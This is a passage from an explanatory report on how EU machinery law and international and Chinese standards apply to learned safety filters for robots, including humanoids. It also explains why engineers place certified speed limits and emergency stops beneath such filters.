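Most of the value networks described here stop learning before deployment. The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour", so it is disputed whether a network that has stopped learning has it.

Intertek (2025), a certification company, argues that the regulation covers systems that stop learning after training, and explicitly includes those trained by reinforcement learning. It reasons that the regulation targets the unpredictability of learned behaviour, which is the same whether or not learning continues. Intertek sells assessments of this kind, so it would gain from a broad reading.

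The wording offers some support for the opposite view. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Control systems in the new regulation*, a French engineering reference, treats machine learning and self-evolving behaviour as two separate properties. If every trained network were self-evolving, the second condition would add nothing to the first. On this reading, the two entries would cover a filter that updates its weights during operation but not a frozen network. Filters that keep their weights but adjust a threshold or a disturbance estimate would fall somewhere in between.

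The European Commission is preparing a guide to the regulation, but it has not settled the question. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reported on 11 November 2026 that four chapters of the Commission's guide had appeared and that the editorial group had not fully approved the text on AI-supported safety functions. The Commission told its expert group that the finished guide will not be binding.

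Even under a narrow reading, the manufacturer might still need an outside assessment. The regulation's second list includes logic units that ensure safety functions and devices that detect people. Manufacturers may assess these products themselves only if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from the French occupational risk body EUROGIP, noted in August that no such standards yet existed for AI. A frozen filter that counted as a logic unit would therefore also need assessment by a notified body, at least for now.

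### The gap until 2028

In July 2026 the European Union exempted machinery from direct application of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, to avoid applying two overlapping laws to one machine. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act to support their claim of compliance.

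Ståhl and Romani (2026) present the trade unions' objection in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*. They imagine a forklift whose AI-controlled emergency brake fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind boxes, with no record to show whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. They fear that the replacement rules will be weaker and think the wait until 2028 puts workers at risk.

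The objection about content is stronger than the one about timing, because nobody can yet say how completely the new requirements will match the old ones. The same amending law postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for AI in products to 2 August 2028, so those rules would not have protected the forklift driver's colleague any earlier. In the meantime, the Machinery Regulation's general requirements still apply, including the rule that errors in a control system's logic must not lead to hazardous situations.

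### Robot safety standards in late 2026

Standards turn such general requirements into tests and design rules, but the main ones for walking robots are still missing. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) summarises a trade magazine's guide, which found that none of the five ISO texts it checked for humanoids and legged robots had been published. The table shows the status of the main standards. The entries for the two unpublished ISO texts are as of September 2026.

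| Standard | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots and their installation | Revised edition published in 2025 |
| ISO 13482 | Personal-care and other service robots | 2014 edition published; new edition in final approval |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial mobile robots that must actively balance, including two-legged ones | In preparation, no publication date |
| Six Chinese national standards | Humanoids | Published; in force from 1 April 2027 |

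Different standards can apply to the same humanoid depending on its use, so a buyer has to decide first whether it will work on a production line or serve people.

China has moved faster. Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) describes the six standards, including one for a shared simulation platform that tests different companies' robots in the same scenes under the same rules. Most of the figures in the article concern performance, such as picking up rigid objects in at least 90% of attempts. The robot must also recompute its whole-body motion at least every 20 milliseconds, so a filter that takes 40 milliseconds could not check every update. The recommended top speed near people is 0.5 m/s. A draft plan described in Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) calls for at least 100 key standards by 2028, including some on testing and safety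 governance.

### A learned filter above a simpler layer

Engineers can use a learned filter without fully trusting it, because other layers of protection sit below it. The first is a separate safety controller, which runs a small program on certified hardware. It limits speed and force and stops the robot if a person enters a protected zone. The emergency stop sits below both. Each layer can overrule the ones above it, and the task software must not be able to bypass the protection, as Tsai and colleagues stress.

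The lower layer is easier to certify because engineers know how its parts fail. They can calculate the failure rate of a brake circuit from the failure rates of its components and add a second circuit in case the first breaks. A network's errors come from its training rather than wear, so a second copy would make the same mistake at the same moment.

A layer as simple as a speed limit can greatly reduce the harm done when V is wrong. At 0.5 m/s, the braking robot from the earlier examples stops in 6 centimetres on the dry floor and 13 on the slippery one. From 4 m/s, it would need 8 metres on the slippery floor. If V is wrong about the floor at the lower speed, the error in stopping distance is only a few centimetres, and a collision has one sixty-fourth of the energy of one at 4 m/s. However, the robot takes eight times as long to cross the room.

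Developers need to include the safety controller's limits when they train V. If V is trained for a robot that can dodge at 2 m/s but the controller limits it to 0.5 m/s, the filter will rely on escapes the robot can't perform. The controller's limits don't address hazards unrelated to speed or force. A slow arm can still drag a pitcher off a table by a snagged cord, and an emergency stop leaves the wax on the hotplate.

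This arrangement is hardest to apply to humanoids. The European Union requires an emergency stop to act as quickly as possible without creating additional risks, except on machines where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. Since a walking robot can't stop safely by cutting its power, the bottom layer has to include sensors and balance software, which make that layer much harder to certify.

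Layering may also affect whether the learned filter legally counts as a safety function. If the certified layer reduces the risk of injury enough by itself, a manufacturer could argue that the filter above it is an extra. That argument fails if the robot needs the filter to be acceptably safe, for example when running faster near people.

The published trials described here took place in simulators, laboratories and researchers' test courses, so they don't show a learned value-function filter protecting robots in commercial service. A manufacturer could be using one without publishing anything about it.
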